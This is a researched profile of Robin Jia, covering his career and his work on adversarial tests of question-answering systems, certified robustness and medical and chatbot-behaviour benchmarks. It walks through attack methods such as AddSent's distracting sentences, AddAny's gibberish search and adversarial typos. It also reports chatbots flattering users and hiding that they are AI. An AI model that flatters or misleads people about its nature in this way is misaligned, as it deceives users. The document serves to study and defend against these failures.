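# Robin Jia: career and research from Stanford to USC

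## Career from Stanford to USC, collaborators and students

Robin Jia is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Southern California (USC). He works in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to read, classify, respond to or write text, and studies how these systems work and whether they are reliable. He earned his PhD at Stanford University in 2020 under Percy Liang, spent a year at Facebook AI Research and then joined USC, where he leads the Allegro Lab. Two papers from his Stanford years won awards at the field's main conferences.

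Most of Jia's recent research is on language models, which are neural networks that learn from a very large body of writing to predict text and can then answer questions and do other tasks. When he started his doctorate, most NLP systems did one task each, and much of his early work dates from that period.

### Stanford

Jia worked in computational biology before he turned to language research. As a Stanford undergraduate, he joined David Dill's research group in June 2011, when he had finished only one substantial computer science course, and worked on software that uses laboratory measurements to sort cells into groups. In October 2012 he moved to computational genomics with Gill Bejerano, who later supervised his honours thesis. Jia describes the project on his homepage as a way to predict the function of conserved noncoding elements. These are stretches of DNA that do not code for proteins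 but have changed little over evolution, which suggests that they do something useful. His software looked for matches between each element's evolutionary history and known traits of the species.

In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (2020), Jia recalls that he began the PhD with no research experience outside computational biology and had "somehow decided" that if he was going to change fields, he wanted NLP. Liang agreed to take him into the group for a trial period, as a rotation student, and became his adviser. Their first joint paper on Jia's publication list, from 2016, is about semantic parsing, which translates a sentence into a formal query that a computer can run. Jia also led the 18 teaching assistants for a 550-student course that Liang taught.

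Jia did two industry research internships during his doctorate. At Google Research in 2016, he worked with Larry Heck, Dilek Hakkani-Tür and Georgi Nikolov on dialogue systems that learn from a user's feedback. At Microsoft Research in 2018, he worked on machine reading of biomedical papers for precision medicine, with Hoifung Poon as his mentor. Jia credits this internship with reviving his interest in biology. It also led to a 2019 paper with Poon and Cliff Wong on extracting relations among several entities from a whole document.

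His main line of work at Stanford, though, grew out of question answering and the way researchers scored it. They compared systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers. The one that matters most for Jia's early papers is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), in which a span of words from a given Wikipedia paragraph answers each question. Since a system may pick a span that is nearly right, researchers use the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 100% of how far the words of its answer overlap with those of the correct one. Formally, F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the system's words that appear in the correct answer, with recall *R*, the share of the correct answer's words that the system gave:

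F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the agreed answer is "Stanford University" and a system returns "Stanford", its precision is 100%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 score is about 67%.

Both award-winning papers tested SQuAD systems with harder material. The first, with Liang, added distracting sentences to the paragraphs and won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2017 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). The second, with Pranav Rajpurkar and Liang, added questions that the paragraph cannot answer and won the Best Short Paper Award at the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *Robin Jia*, a faculty profile from USC's Marshall business school, calls both "best paper awards", which is slightly imprecise for the EMNLP prize.

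Jia submitted the dissertation in August 2020. Liang, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Manning signed it, and Christopher Potts and Tengyu Ma also served on the committee. The dissertation is about robustness, a system's ability to stay correct when someone alters the input or when the input comes from a different source than the training data. It covers the two cases in separate halves.

The first half concerns small changes to a single input. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a system err, though a person would still answer it correctly, such as a film review with a few words swapped for synonyms or a sentence with typos. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five acceptable versions, the sentence has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, versions, and testing a handful of them gives no guarantee about the rest. Jia therefore looked for training methods that could cover the whole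 set at once.

The second half concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data a system is trained on and the data it is used on. A dataset for question answering or paraphrase detection covers only a small share of the valid inputs, and a model can do well on it with shallow rules of thumb that fail elsewhere. To address this, Jia used harder test data and a different way of choosing training data. He concluded that the best systems of 2020 had serious robustness problems, but that changes to training, word encoding and data collection could fix many of them.

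Several people Jia thanks in his dissertation contributed to these results. Aditi Raghunathan, then also at Stanford, worked with him on both methods in its first half. Stephen Mussmann co-led the data-collection work. Jia also singles out two mentees, Erik Jones and Amita Kamath, who were each first author of a 2020 ACL paper with him and Liang.

### Facebook AI Research and USC

After his PhD, Jia spent a year at Facebook AI Research with Luke Zettlemoyer and Douwe Kiela. He and USC Marshall give his title there as visiting researcher, while USC Dornsife, the university's college of letters and sciences, gives it as postdoctoral researcher. He worked with Kiela and many other co-authors on Dynabench, a platform on which people write test inputs to try to fool current models. He also wrote a paper with Zettlemoyer and Mike Lewis on using question answering to train general-purpose representations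 of text.

Neither Jia's homepage nor his USC profiles say exactly when his appointment there began. He taught his first USC course in spring 2022, so he had arrived by then. *Eleven New Faculty Join USC's Department of Computer Science* (Dawson, 2022) lists the full-time faculty who joined for the 2022/23 academic year and does not include Jia, which fits an earlier start.

His rank has not changed since. USC Stevens School's *Faculty Directory* lists him as Assistant Professor of Computer Science in 2026, and USC Dornsife gave the same title in October of that year. His department was called the Department of Computer Science when Dawson wrote in October 2022. USC Viterbi, the engineering school it belongs to, later announced its current name, the Thomas Lord Department of Computer Science.

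In 2024 USC also launched a School of Advanced Computing inside the engineering school. It is now called the USC Mark and Mary Stevens School of Computing and Artificial Intelligence, named after donors who gave $200 million. Smith (2026) used the Stevens name in June 2026 in *For America's 250th, We Created Commemorative Stamps of Trojan Builders*, before the formal ceremony on October 20 that Cohen (2026) describes in *Moving at the Speed of Light*. Jia's different listed affiliations therefore refer to the same job.

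Jia's largest personal award at USC with a publicly known amount is the Google ML and Systems Junior Faculty Award, which Google first gave in 2025. He received $100,000 in unrestricted funding, and the programme supported more than 50 faculty members at 27 universities, as USC Viterbi reported in *Two USC Professors Win Inaugural Google Junior Faculty Awards* (2025). Google and Cisco also supported him in 2023. In 2024 he received a joint grant from the National Science Foundation and gifts from USC centres backed by Amazon and Capital One. NVIDIA and the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power, provided 200,000 GPU hours for Hubble, a set of language models his group built to study what models retain from their training text. That is a large allocation for a university group, and the project would have been hard to run without it.

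### The Allegro Lab

The lab's name stands for AI, Language, Learning, Generalization, and Robustness. In mid-2026 Jia listed eight PhD students, five of whom had a second adviser at USC.

| PhD student | Co-adviser | Subjects of work with Jia |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny Tian-Zheng Wei | none | Memorization, copyright, regulation of online platforms |
| Ameya Godbole | none | Rare inputs, reliability of automatic fact-checking scores |
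| Wang (Bill) Zhu | Jesse Thomason | Planning, multi-step questions, medical questions |
| Ting-Yun (Charlotte) Chang | Jesse Thomason | Location of memorized text inside models, model compression |
| Deqing Fu | Vatsal Sharan | Learning from examples in a prompt, models that handle images |
| Tianyi Zhou | Vatsal Sharan | Arithmetic and the representation of numbers |
| Yuqing Yang | none | When models retract wrong answers |
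| Muru Zhang | Swabha Swayamdipta | Removal of knowledge from trained models, model compression |

The co-advisers are also among Jia's most frequent co-authors. His publication list up to mid-2026 has nine papers with Thomason, many on planning or on systems that combine language with vision. The five with Sharan tend to be mathematical, on topics such as how a model does addition or what algorithm it learns for a simple statistical problem. Swayamdipta, who joined USC in 2022, co-wrote two papers, including one about marking documents so that their owner can detect whether a model was trained on them.

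Two other colleagues are equally important collaborators, though neither co-advises any of his PhD students. Xiang Ren, an associate professor, has co-authored seven papers with Jia since 2022, on subjects that include predicting a model's performance on a task before testing it. Willie Neiswanger, an assistant professor, has co-authored five, including Hubble.

ALLeGRo Lab's page lists former undergraduates and master's students as alumni but no PhD graduates, so it is too early to judge the group by its doctoral students' careers. Several of the undergraduates did substantial research before they left. Ryan Wang, now a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, co-led the lab's first paper on data watermarks with Wei. Lorena Yan went to Columbia for a PhD after writing a paper with Jia on how models answer questions with many correct answers. Harvey Yiyun Fu went to the University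 of Chicago for a PhD, and Qilin Ye went to Duke for a master's degree. Ye's paper on how a model learns to tell whether two points in a network are connected appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

### The research agenda

Jia's descriptions of his research focus have changed over the years. Underline's speaker profile, *Robin Jia*, which still uses the department's old name, gives his focus as systems robust to distribution shift. USC Dornsife lists robustness and question answering. His USC Marshall profile gives the focus as the scientific understanding of large language models, which is also the first of four questions on his 2026 homepage.

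That question starts from a complaint that engineers can build language models far better than scientists can explain them. Jia wants to find the mechanisms behind particular abilities, such as recalling a fact, handling numbers, repeating a passage from the training data, and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from a few examples in the prompt without further training. He hopes that explanations will lead to better systems, and he points to work on the mathematical abilities of models as a case where they have. In slides for a fall 2024 course, Jia (2024) divided the scientific study of language models into analysis of their internals, study of their behaviour from outside, and study of the external forces that act on them.

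The next question on the homepage is how technical research can help with law and policy. Wei, Jia and others, including the legal scholar Jonathan H. Choi, proposed analysing copyright claims against language models by asking whether the model's design makes for "fair learning". Wei and Jia also worked with Frederike Zufall, another legal scholar, on the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, and on what its requirement of "accuracy" in content moderation could mean in measurable terms. Data watermarks, which are also relevant to this question, are random markings that a copyright holder puts into documents before publication so that a statistical test can later detect whether a model was trained on them.

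The oldest part of Jia's research programme is the study of how to benchmark language models. He traces it to the 2017 EMNLP paper and to a 2020 paper on systems that decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong. At USC he has extended it to rare inputs and to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In a recent project with oncologists, his group tested models on cancer patients' questions that contain false assumptions and found that the models often failed to correct them.

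His last question is how to use language models on tasks that need complex reasoning. He favours pairing a model with a conventional program that does the part the model does badly. For long planning problems, that program is a symbolic solver, which searches for a sequence of steps under explicit rules. For bugs in large codebases, it is a program that analyses the code's meaning. His group has also trained smaller models to write out chains of reasoning before they answer. This question is the most applied of the four and the furthest from his thesis.

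Robustness is no longer the heading of any of the four, although it is still in the lab's name and is part of the benchmarking work throughout. The workshops he has helped to organise shifted in the same way, from machine reading (2018, 2019 and 2021) to adversarial data collection (2022) and then memorization (2025). In his call for PhD students to start in fall 2026, Jia asked for people interested in policy questions such as copyright, applications to fields like medicine, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a model carry out a behaviour, and how.

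## Tests that expose what language systems fail to understand

### Worst cases and averages

The best system in the original SQuAD paper, from June 2016, had an F1 score of 51.0%. By August 2020, the best system on SQuAD scored 95.4%, higher than the 91.2% that researchers had measured for people. As early as 2018, some news outlets reported that computers could now read better than humans. Jia rejects this conclusion in the introduction to his dissertation because SQuAD is so narrow. In his view, a system has solved question answering only if no adversary can find a paragraph and a question that are easy for a person but that the system answers incorrectly.

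Jia traces this standard to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator asks questions to find out whether an unseen partner is a machine. Because the interrogator will pick the questions most likely to expose a machine, the machine has to be ready for any question. Jia concedes that this standard was unrealistic for the models of 2020 and gives researchers no practical guidance on which questions to try. He therefore works with restricted adversaries, which can make only certain kinds of changes to an input.

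Average accuracy is the right measure for someone who asks a system many ordinary questions, provided that the test questions resemble the user's own and all errors are about equally serious. Jia gives an example of each condition failing. A model with an F1 score of 86.5% on SQuAD scored only 35.6% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions in the same format, although the same kind of model did far better there once its training included TriviaQA data. In 2017, Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic post that said "Good morning" into a Hebrew phrase meaning "Attack them". An average would count this as a single error, but Israeli police arrested the man who wrote the post and held him for several hours.

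Average accuracy is better for choosing between two systems for routine work, because a worst-case score does not measure how often the hard cases come up. Jia's first paper on the subject aimed to find out whether systems get their right answers for the right reasons, and a worst-case test is more useful for that.

### Distracting sentences

By 2017, researchers suspected that a system could answer many SQuAD questions by looking for a phrase of the right type near words from the question. Jia and Liang tested this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) by adding a sentence to the end of each paragraph. The new sentence shared many words with the question but did not answer it, so anyone who understood the paragraph could ignore it.

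In their notation, a test example has a paragraph *p*, a question *q* and a correct answer *a*. An adversary *A* is a function that turns this example into a new one, sometimes after consulting the model *f*. The model's adversarial accuracy is its average F1 score, written *v*, on the altered test set *D*:

Adv(*f*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *v*(*A*(*p*, *q*, *a*, *f*), *f*)

Here, the adversary returns (*p* + *s*, *q*, *a*), the original example with a sentence *s* added to the end of the paragraph. The score is meaningful only if a person would still answer *a*, so *s* must not contradict that answer.

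The main adversary, AddSent, generates the sentence *s* in four steps. One example in the paper pairs a paragraph about Nikola Tesla's departure for Prague with the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?"

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and it replaces names and numbers with words that tend to appear in similar contexts. The question becomes "What city did Tadakatsu move to in 1881?"
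2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list of 26 types with a stock answer for each. "Prague" becomes "Chicago".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, which is often clumsy: "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881."
4. Five crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, each correct the sentence. Three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the true answer. The final sentence is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

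AddSent then tries all the approved versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. In the Tesla example, the model changed its answer from Prague to Chicago. A simpler variant, AddOneSent, picks one approved version at random without testing any of them on the model.

AddAny generates text that need not be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and changes them one at a time. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question, then keeps whichever lowers the model's expected F1 score the most. The result is gibberish. In a five-word illustration, the text was "tesla move move other george", and the model answered "george". AddAny is more damaging than AddSent but less practical as an attack, because it can need thousands of queries per example and requires the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers.

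The table gives average F1 scores in percent. Jia and Liang developed their method on four of the sixteen systems and used the other twelve to check that it generalized. The last row comes from Jia's dissertation, where he repeated the test on BERT, a later and much stronger language model.

| Who answered | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 | not run |
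| Four of these systems | 75.7 | 31.3 | 43.4 | 6.7 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 | not run |
| BERT (several models combined) | 91.5 | 61.1 | 70.7 | not run |

The human scores show that the altered paragraphs were still readable. People lost 13 points on AddSent, but most of that loss did not come from the added sentences. AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a question, so an ordinary mistake on any version lowers the score. People took their answer from the added sentence in only 27.3% of their new errors, compared with 96.6% for the four main systems. On AddOneSent, where each question has one version, people lost only 3.4 points. Jia and Liang also read 100 of one system's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could count as an answer.

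They called the weakness overstability. In computer vision, an adversarial example is usually an image with a little added noise that changes the model's output but not what the image means to a person. The SQuAD systems had the opposite problem. They treated a sentence as if it still answered the question even after a few changed words had given it a different meaning. Other results also pointed to word matching. For example, one system was more likely to withstand the attack when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph.

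Training a system on the attack did little to protect it from a modified version. Jia and Liang retrained one system on paragraphs with uncorrected AddSent sentences, and its score on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. They then changed the set of fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. The retrained system scored 39.2% on this version, barely better than the 34.3% of a system without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject particular fake answers. A good score on AddSent is therefore weak evidence of understanding if the developers trained the system on AddSent.

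BERT's result is more encouraging because the model beat every 2017 system on AddSent by more than 14 points. It still scored more than 18 points below people on both versions of the test, despite nearly matching them on the original paragraphs. All these scores are too old to be used to judge a current model. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), which urges caution in reporting how NLP systems fail, thanks Jia and others for conversations that helped develop its ideas.

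### Questions without an answer

In the original SQuAD, every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could always guess the most likely span. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that their paragraphs do not answer. A system had to recognise these and abstain. For a paragraph about Tesla, such a question might be "What grade did Tesla receive in Greek?" The paragraph mentions both grades and Greek but says that he never studied the language.

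Crowdworkers wrote the new unanswerable questions to look like answerable ones. Earlier datasets had used programs to generate unanswerable questions, and these were easy to spot. The AddSent retraining experiment suggests that this was because models can learn the patterns a fixed program produces. With the new questions, a strong system that had scored 86% on the original SQuAD scored only 66%.

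SQuAD 2.0 was difficult for systems at first, but by August 2020 the best one scored 93.0%, compared with 89.5% for people. Jia's worst-case argument applies to this result too, because the systems had trained on questions collected in the same way as the test questions.

Human-written questions are also expensive. In a 2023 interview for the Knowing Machines podcast, part of Engelberg Center Live!'s *Dataset Creators*, Jia explained that neural networks learned poorly from a few examples but could do well with 100,000 question-answer pairs. A research team with a limited budget therefore has "one shot" at collecting a dataset of that size and little chance to revise it. Hiring more crowdworkers speeds up the job, but some will misunderstand the instructions or submit spam, so the team needs a lot of quality control. This is especially important for a dataset like SQuAD 2.0, where a system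 loses points for correctly answering a question that a worker wrongly marked as unanswerable. Dynabench, which Jia had worked on at Facebook, also relies on people to write its adversarial inputs.

A system can also fail when the answer is in the paragraph, particularly if the text is unlike its training data. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied how to predict when a system is likely to be wrong. Models are overconfident on unfamiliar material, so the obvious method of answering only when the system assigns a high probability to its best answer works badly there. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict the first model's errors, and the system abstained when an error seemed likely. The calibrator worked better when its training included the first model's behavior on questions from outside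 SQuAD, even if those questions came from a different source than the test questions.

They tested the method on mixtures of SQuAD and five other datasets. With the calibrator, the system could answer 56% of questions while keeping 80% of its answers correct, compared with 48% when it used the model's own probabilities. For every 1,000 questions, the user gets 64 more correct answers and 16 more wrong ones. Someone who cannot accept an error rate of one in five would have to set a stricter target and get fewer answers.

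### False assumptions in patients' questions

When a question rests on a false assumption, abstaining helps little because the person who asked needs a correction. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how language models handle such questions from cancer patients. Jia was the senior author of the paper, which the team presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

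The project began with a small study in which three physicians who specialise in cancer and blood disorders rated answers to 25 questions from the website of CancerCare, a support organisation. They did not know which answers came from language models and which from the licensed social workers who had replied on the site. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 4.13, Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.91, Llama 3.1 405B 3.57 and the social workers 3.20. However, the physicians noticed that the models often did not correct patients' mistaken beliefs. In one example, a woman with advanced lymphoma has heard from companions that she will get no treatment, and her child asks what to expect. The model describes palliative care but does not mention that even advanced lymphoma is sometimes curable.

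To measure this failure, Zhu and colleagues collected 994 common myths about cancer treatment. For each myth, a language model wrote patient questions that took it for granted and then answered them, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer corrected the myth. The researchers kept questions that the model had failed. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in turn to write and answer the questions, so that the set would not be hard for only one model.

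Physicians then reviewed 888 of the resulting questions. They accepted 585 for the benchmark and found 150 that contained no false assumption, which became a second test set. The researchers discarded the other 153 because the proposed correction was unsound or did not address the mistake. On a sample of 90 questions, all three physicians agreed 83% of the time.

Of the 17 models Zhu and colleagues tested, GPT-5 did best, fully correcting 42.1% of the false assumptions, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 41.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet at 40.0%. GPT-4o corrected only 5.8%, but the comparison is unfair because about half of the questions in the initial pool were ones it had already failed. The newer models' scores are more informative because those models were not used to choose the questions. Still, the benchmark consists of questions that older models got wrong, so GPT-5's score does not mean that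 it misses most false assumptions in everyday use. All three leading models also have successors.

Telling a model to watch for false assumptions helped, but it also made the model worse at answering sound questions. With an automatically optimised warning in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the benchmark rose from 41% to 88%. On the 150 questions without a false assumption, its accuracy fell from 96% to 68%, and it also did worse on five standard medical benchmarks. A system of several cooperating GPT-4o agents, with one added to look for false assumptions, did even worse, wrongly finding one in 65% of the sound questions. (The paper's abstract gives 80% accuracy and 41% false alarms for the warning prompts, but no single system in its results table has both figures.) A patient with a sound question could get an unnecessary correction, so a warning in the prompt is a poor fix on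 its own.

Two other research groups have found similar problems with questions that people actually ask. *MedRedFlag* (2026) compares language models with clinicians on more than 1,100 health questions from Reddit that require redirecting the person rather than answering directly. The models often answered anyway, even when they had detected the faulty premise, which suggests that better detection alone would not be enough. In *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and Wong (2026; Furong Jia, not Robin Jia) found that false assumptions are more likely to appear when a person's earlier questions also contained mistakes. Models that did well on other benchmarks had trouble spotting these assumptions.

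### The social behaviour of chatbots

Jia's most recent benchmark, *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tests whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as human, grow attached to them or keep talking for longer than is good for the user. Because these failures are not factual errors that a Wikipedia paragraph or a physician could settle, the researchers wrote a code of conduct with advice from psychologists and specialists in online safety. The benchmark covers nine of the code's requirements, including that a chatbot should not flatter users without being asked, claim to have feelings or a body, present itself as a substitute for human company, or hide that it is an AI from someone who seems to take it for a person. An informed adult can override these defaults, for instance by asking for role-play.

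The test questions come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues used increasingly capable models to search 1.4 million English opening messages for casual ones that had received a reply that broke the code. After removing duplicates and errors, they had 322 messages. They added 647 more by having models rewrite other real messages to make a violation more likely. Seven annotators could not tell the real messages from the rewritten ones. The benchmark has 969 messages and 3,147 checks, each used to test whether a reply to a given message breaks a given requirement.

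For each check, at least one of three older models had already broken the requirement. As with *Cancer-Myth*, the scores therefore measure behaviour on difficult inputs, not how often a chatbot misbehaves in ordinary conversation. A violation is a behaviour that earlier research links to risk, but the researchers did not measure harm to users.

Across 26 models, xAI's Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8%. Grok 3, released 19 months earlier, had the highest, at 67.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke 19.2% of the checks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 broke 28.6%, although both beat Grok 4.7 on a general index of ability. Extra reasoning did not help Claude Opus 4.6, which broke 30.8% of the checks without it and between 30.9% and 31.6% with it. Huang and colleagues conclude that these failures come from how developers shape a model's social behaviour, and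 that more capability will not necessarily remove them.

Progress was uneven across the requirements. Even Grok 4.7 failed to disclose that it was an AI in 53.1% of the relevant checks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse on this requirement than Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.6 graded all the replies, including its own, which is a possible concern, but the ranking barely changed when models from OpenAI or Google did the grading.

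The researchers published the 969 messages in May 2026, so developers could have trained later models on them. To check for this, they withheld 229 longer conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable and a later one was not. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again had the lowest violation rates, at 20.1% and 24.0%, which suggests that their improvement was not limited to the published messages. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place on opening messages to fourteenth of 16 models on the longer conversations, mainly because it flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in them.

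## Training methods and data that make models more robust

Retraining a SQuAD system on AddSent's distracting sentences did little to protect it from a modified version of the attack. Word swaps are even harder to cover with extra training examples because they can be combined in so many ways. A ten-word sentence with five options per word has 5¹⁰ versions, which a computer could check, but most real texts are longer. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews that a system must label as positive or negative, the median review has about 10³¹ versions, and one has 10²⁷¹.

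### Certified training

Those counts come from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), in which Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues trained models that could handle all the versions at once. In their set-up, an attacker may replace every word with one of up to eight words of similar meaning, as long as the result is still plausible English. Even one swap can change an ordinary model's prediction. One such model correctly labelled a review as negative when it contained "I've finally found a movie worse than", but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

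The aim was certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no allowed combination of swaps can change the model's output on a given input. The method, interval bound propagation, came from computer vision. A neural network represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, so a word and its substitutes are a handful of points in space. The method encloses these points in the smallest box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Ten boxes cover all 5¹⁰ versions of the ten-word sentence, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the text instead of the number of combinations.

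Next, the method calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take if its inputs were anywhere in their boxes. Most layers compute weighted sums. If a unit adds up inputs *x*ⱼ with weights *a*ⱼ and a constant *b*, and each input lies between *ℓ*ⱼ and *u*ⱼ, the unit's highest possible value is

*u* = Σ(positive *a*ⱼ) *a*ⱼ*u*ⱼ + Σ(negative *a*ⱼ) *a*ⱼ*ℓ*ⱼ + *b*

Swapping *u*ⱼ and *ℓ*ⱼ gives the lowest value. These bounds become the input intervals for the next layer, and the process repeats up to the output.

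In an invented example, a review consists of the single word "best", its substitutes are "better" and "finest", and the vectors for the three words are (2, 1), (1, 0) and (3, 1), respectively.

1. The first coordinate ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, which gives the box.
2. A hidden unit computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂. Its highest possible value is 2 × 3 − 0 = 6, and its lowest is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1.
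3. The output layer subtracts 0.5 and labels the review positive if the result is above zero. The result must lie between 0.5 and 5.5, so the review is positive whichever word the attacker picks.

The three words give the hidden unit values of 3, 2 and 5, but the interval is wider, from 1 to 6, because the box has corners where there is no word. If the output layer subtracted 1.5 instead, all three words would still give a positive result, but the interval would run from −0.5 to 4.5 and the method could not certify the review. A certificate is therefore always valid, but the method can fail to certify a review even when no attack exists.

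Training can make the intervals tighter. A model learns by reducing its loss, a number that is high when its predictions are bad. For each training example *z*, Jia and colleagues combined the ordinary loss *f* with the upper bound *u* on the loss under the worst possible swaps:

minimise Σ [(1 − *κ*) *f*(*z*) + *κ* *u*(*z*)]

The setting *κ*, between 0 and 1, controls how much the worst case counts. The researchers started with tiny boxes and expanded them during training, because starting with full-sized boxes lowered certified accuracy by 5 points. The network also learned to rearrange the word vectors before the method drew the boxes, so that similar words would fit in a small box. Without this step, they could certify at most 52.2% of reviews.

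On IMDB, their best model was a small convolutional network, which reads short runs of neighbouring words. After ordinary training, it labelled only 7.9% of reviews correctly when a search algorithm chose the swaps. Training on four random variants of each review raised this to 35.2%, and certified training raised it to 75.0%. (Jia gives the improvement as 10% to 75% in the abstract of his dissertation. The best of the ordinary models, a simpler one that averages word vectors, scored 9.6%.)

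A search can miss a successful attack, so 75.0% is an upper limit on the model's true worst-case accuracy. The interval method gives a lower limit of 74.2%, so a better attack could reduce the measured accuracy by at most 0.8 points. For the model trained on random variants, the lower limit is 0.3%, so its true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The certified model scored only 86% even on its training reviews, and making it larger did not help. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long, but checking certificates for 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, compared with more than three hours for the attack.

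Certified training had a smaller advantage on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. Its accuracy under attack was 75%, compared with 71% for training on random variants. The attacker could change only one short sentence, so random variants covered more of the possible changes.

The main technical limit is the size of the network, because each layer can widen the intervals, and in a deep network they become too wide to be useful. In 2022, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reported that interval bounds gave no usable result for BERT, which is far smaller than current language models. The same paper used a different method to certify 76.5% of IMDB reviews, so the obstacle is specific to interval bounds. All of these guarantees are for systems that choose from a few labels. Jia and colleagues left open whether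 interval bounds could be useful for systems that generate text, such as translators.

### Robust encodings

A simpler defence is to replace each group of interchangeable words with one shared symbol before the text reaches the model. Swapping words within a group then doesn't change the model's input, and the defence works with a model of any size. For synonyms, this destroys too much meaning. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its substitutes, and those to their own substitutes, 19,122 of 50,000 words fell into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

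*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to typos. In each word, the attacker may insert, delete or replace one letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, but may not change the first or last letter. Even "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million possible versions.

The defence sorts the 100,000 most common words into clusters and gives each cluster one token, the symbol that the model reads. But different words can have the same typo. "Aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or of "aunt". If these words are in different clusters, the system assigns "aut" to the cluster of the more common word, "at", which is wrong when the writer meant "aunt". Putting both words in one cluster solves that problem, but the model can no longer tell them apart.

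Jones and colleagues call the two goals stability and fidelity. Stability is high when all the typos of a word lead to the same token, and fidelity is high when different words keep different tokens. They chose the clusters to maximise a weighted sum:

Φ = *γ* × fidelity + (1 − *γ*) × stability

Both terms give more weight to common words. For the same combined frequency, merging two equally common words reduces fidelity nearly three times as much as merging a word with one that is one-ninth as common. The algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly makes the merger that raises Φ the most, stopping when no merger would raise it. At *γ* = 0, words linked by a shared typo or a chain of shared typos end up in the same cluster. The researchers used *γ* = 0.3, which worked best on held-out film reviews.

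They tested the method with BERT on six classification tasks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| System | Ordinary text | Text with adversarial typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| BERT with the most stable clusters | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| BERT with balanced clusters | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The rise from 7% to 71% understates the improvement because the first three systems faced a limited search, and a better attack could lower their scores further. With the encodings, a sentence's many misspelled versions usually reduce to a few token sequences, so the researchers could test them all and report exact worst-case scores. The same clusters worked for all six tasks, whereas certified training must be repeated for each.

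Accuracy drops by 10 points on text that nobody has tampered with. That loss could be worthwhile for a spam filter, because spammers misspell words on purpose, but not for most other uses. The average also obscures a failure on RTE, a small inference dataset with two possible labels, where worst-case accuracy was 49.8%, about what guessing would achieve.

Certified training and robust encodings protect only against a fixed list of changes. Their guarantees don't cover paraphrases that reorder a sentence or added sentences like AddSent's. Jia accepts this limit in his dissertation, calling resistance to word swaps necessary but clearly not sufficient for systematic understanding. He defends the narrow problem as a good place to develop methods because they must already handle a huge number of combinations. That is a fair defence of the research, but it is little help to someone deploying a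 system whose users can type anything.

### Choosing more useful training data

The other approach is to collect better data. The work Mussmann co-led involved finding pairs of questions on the website Quora that mean the same thing. Standard training sets have a fairly even mix of matching and non-matching pairs, but in a realistic collection non-matching pairs can outnumber matches by 10,000 to 1 or more, so a model trained on the standard data wrongly labels far too many pairs as matches.

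The solution was active learning, which uses the current model to help choose which examples people should label next. Over ten rounds, the system selected a total of 232,100 pairs for labeling, choosing those with the least certain predictions. Average precision, which is high when true matches rank above false ones, rose from 2% to 32%. Part of this gain came from a change of model. With the same model throughout, the score rose from 15.4% to 32.5%. The experiment simulated the labeling process by revealing existing labels on request instead of collecting new ones.

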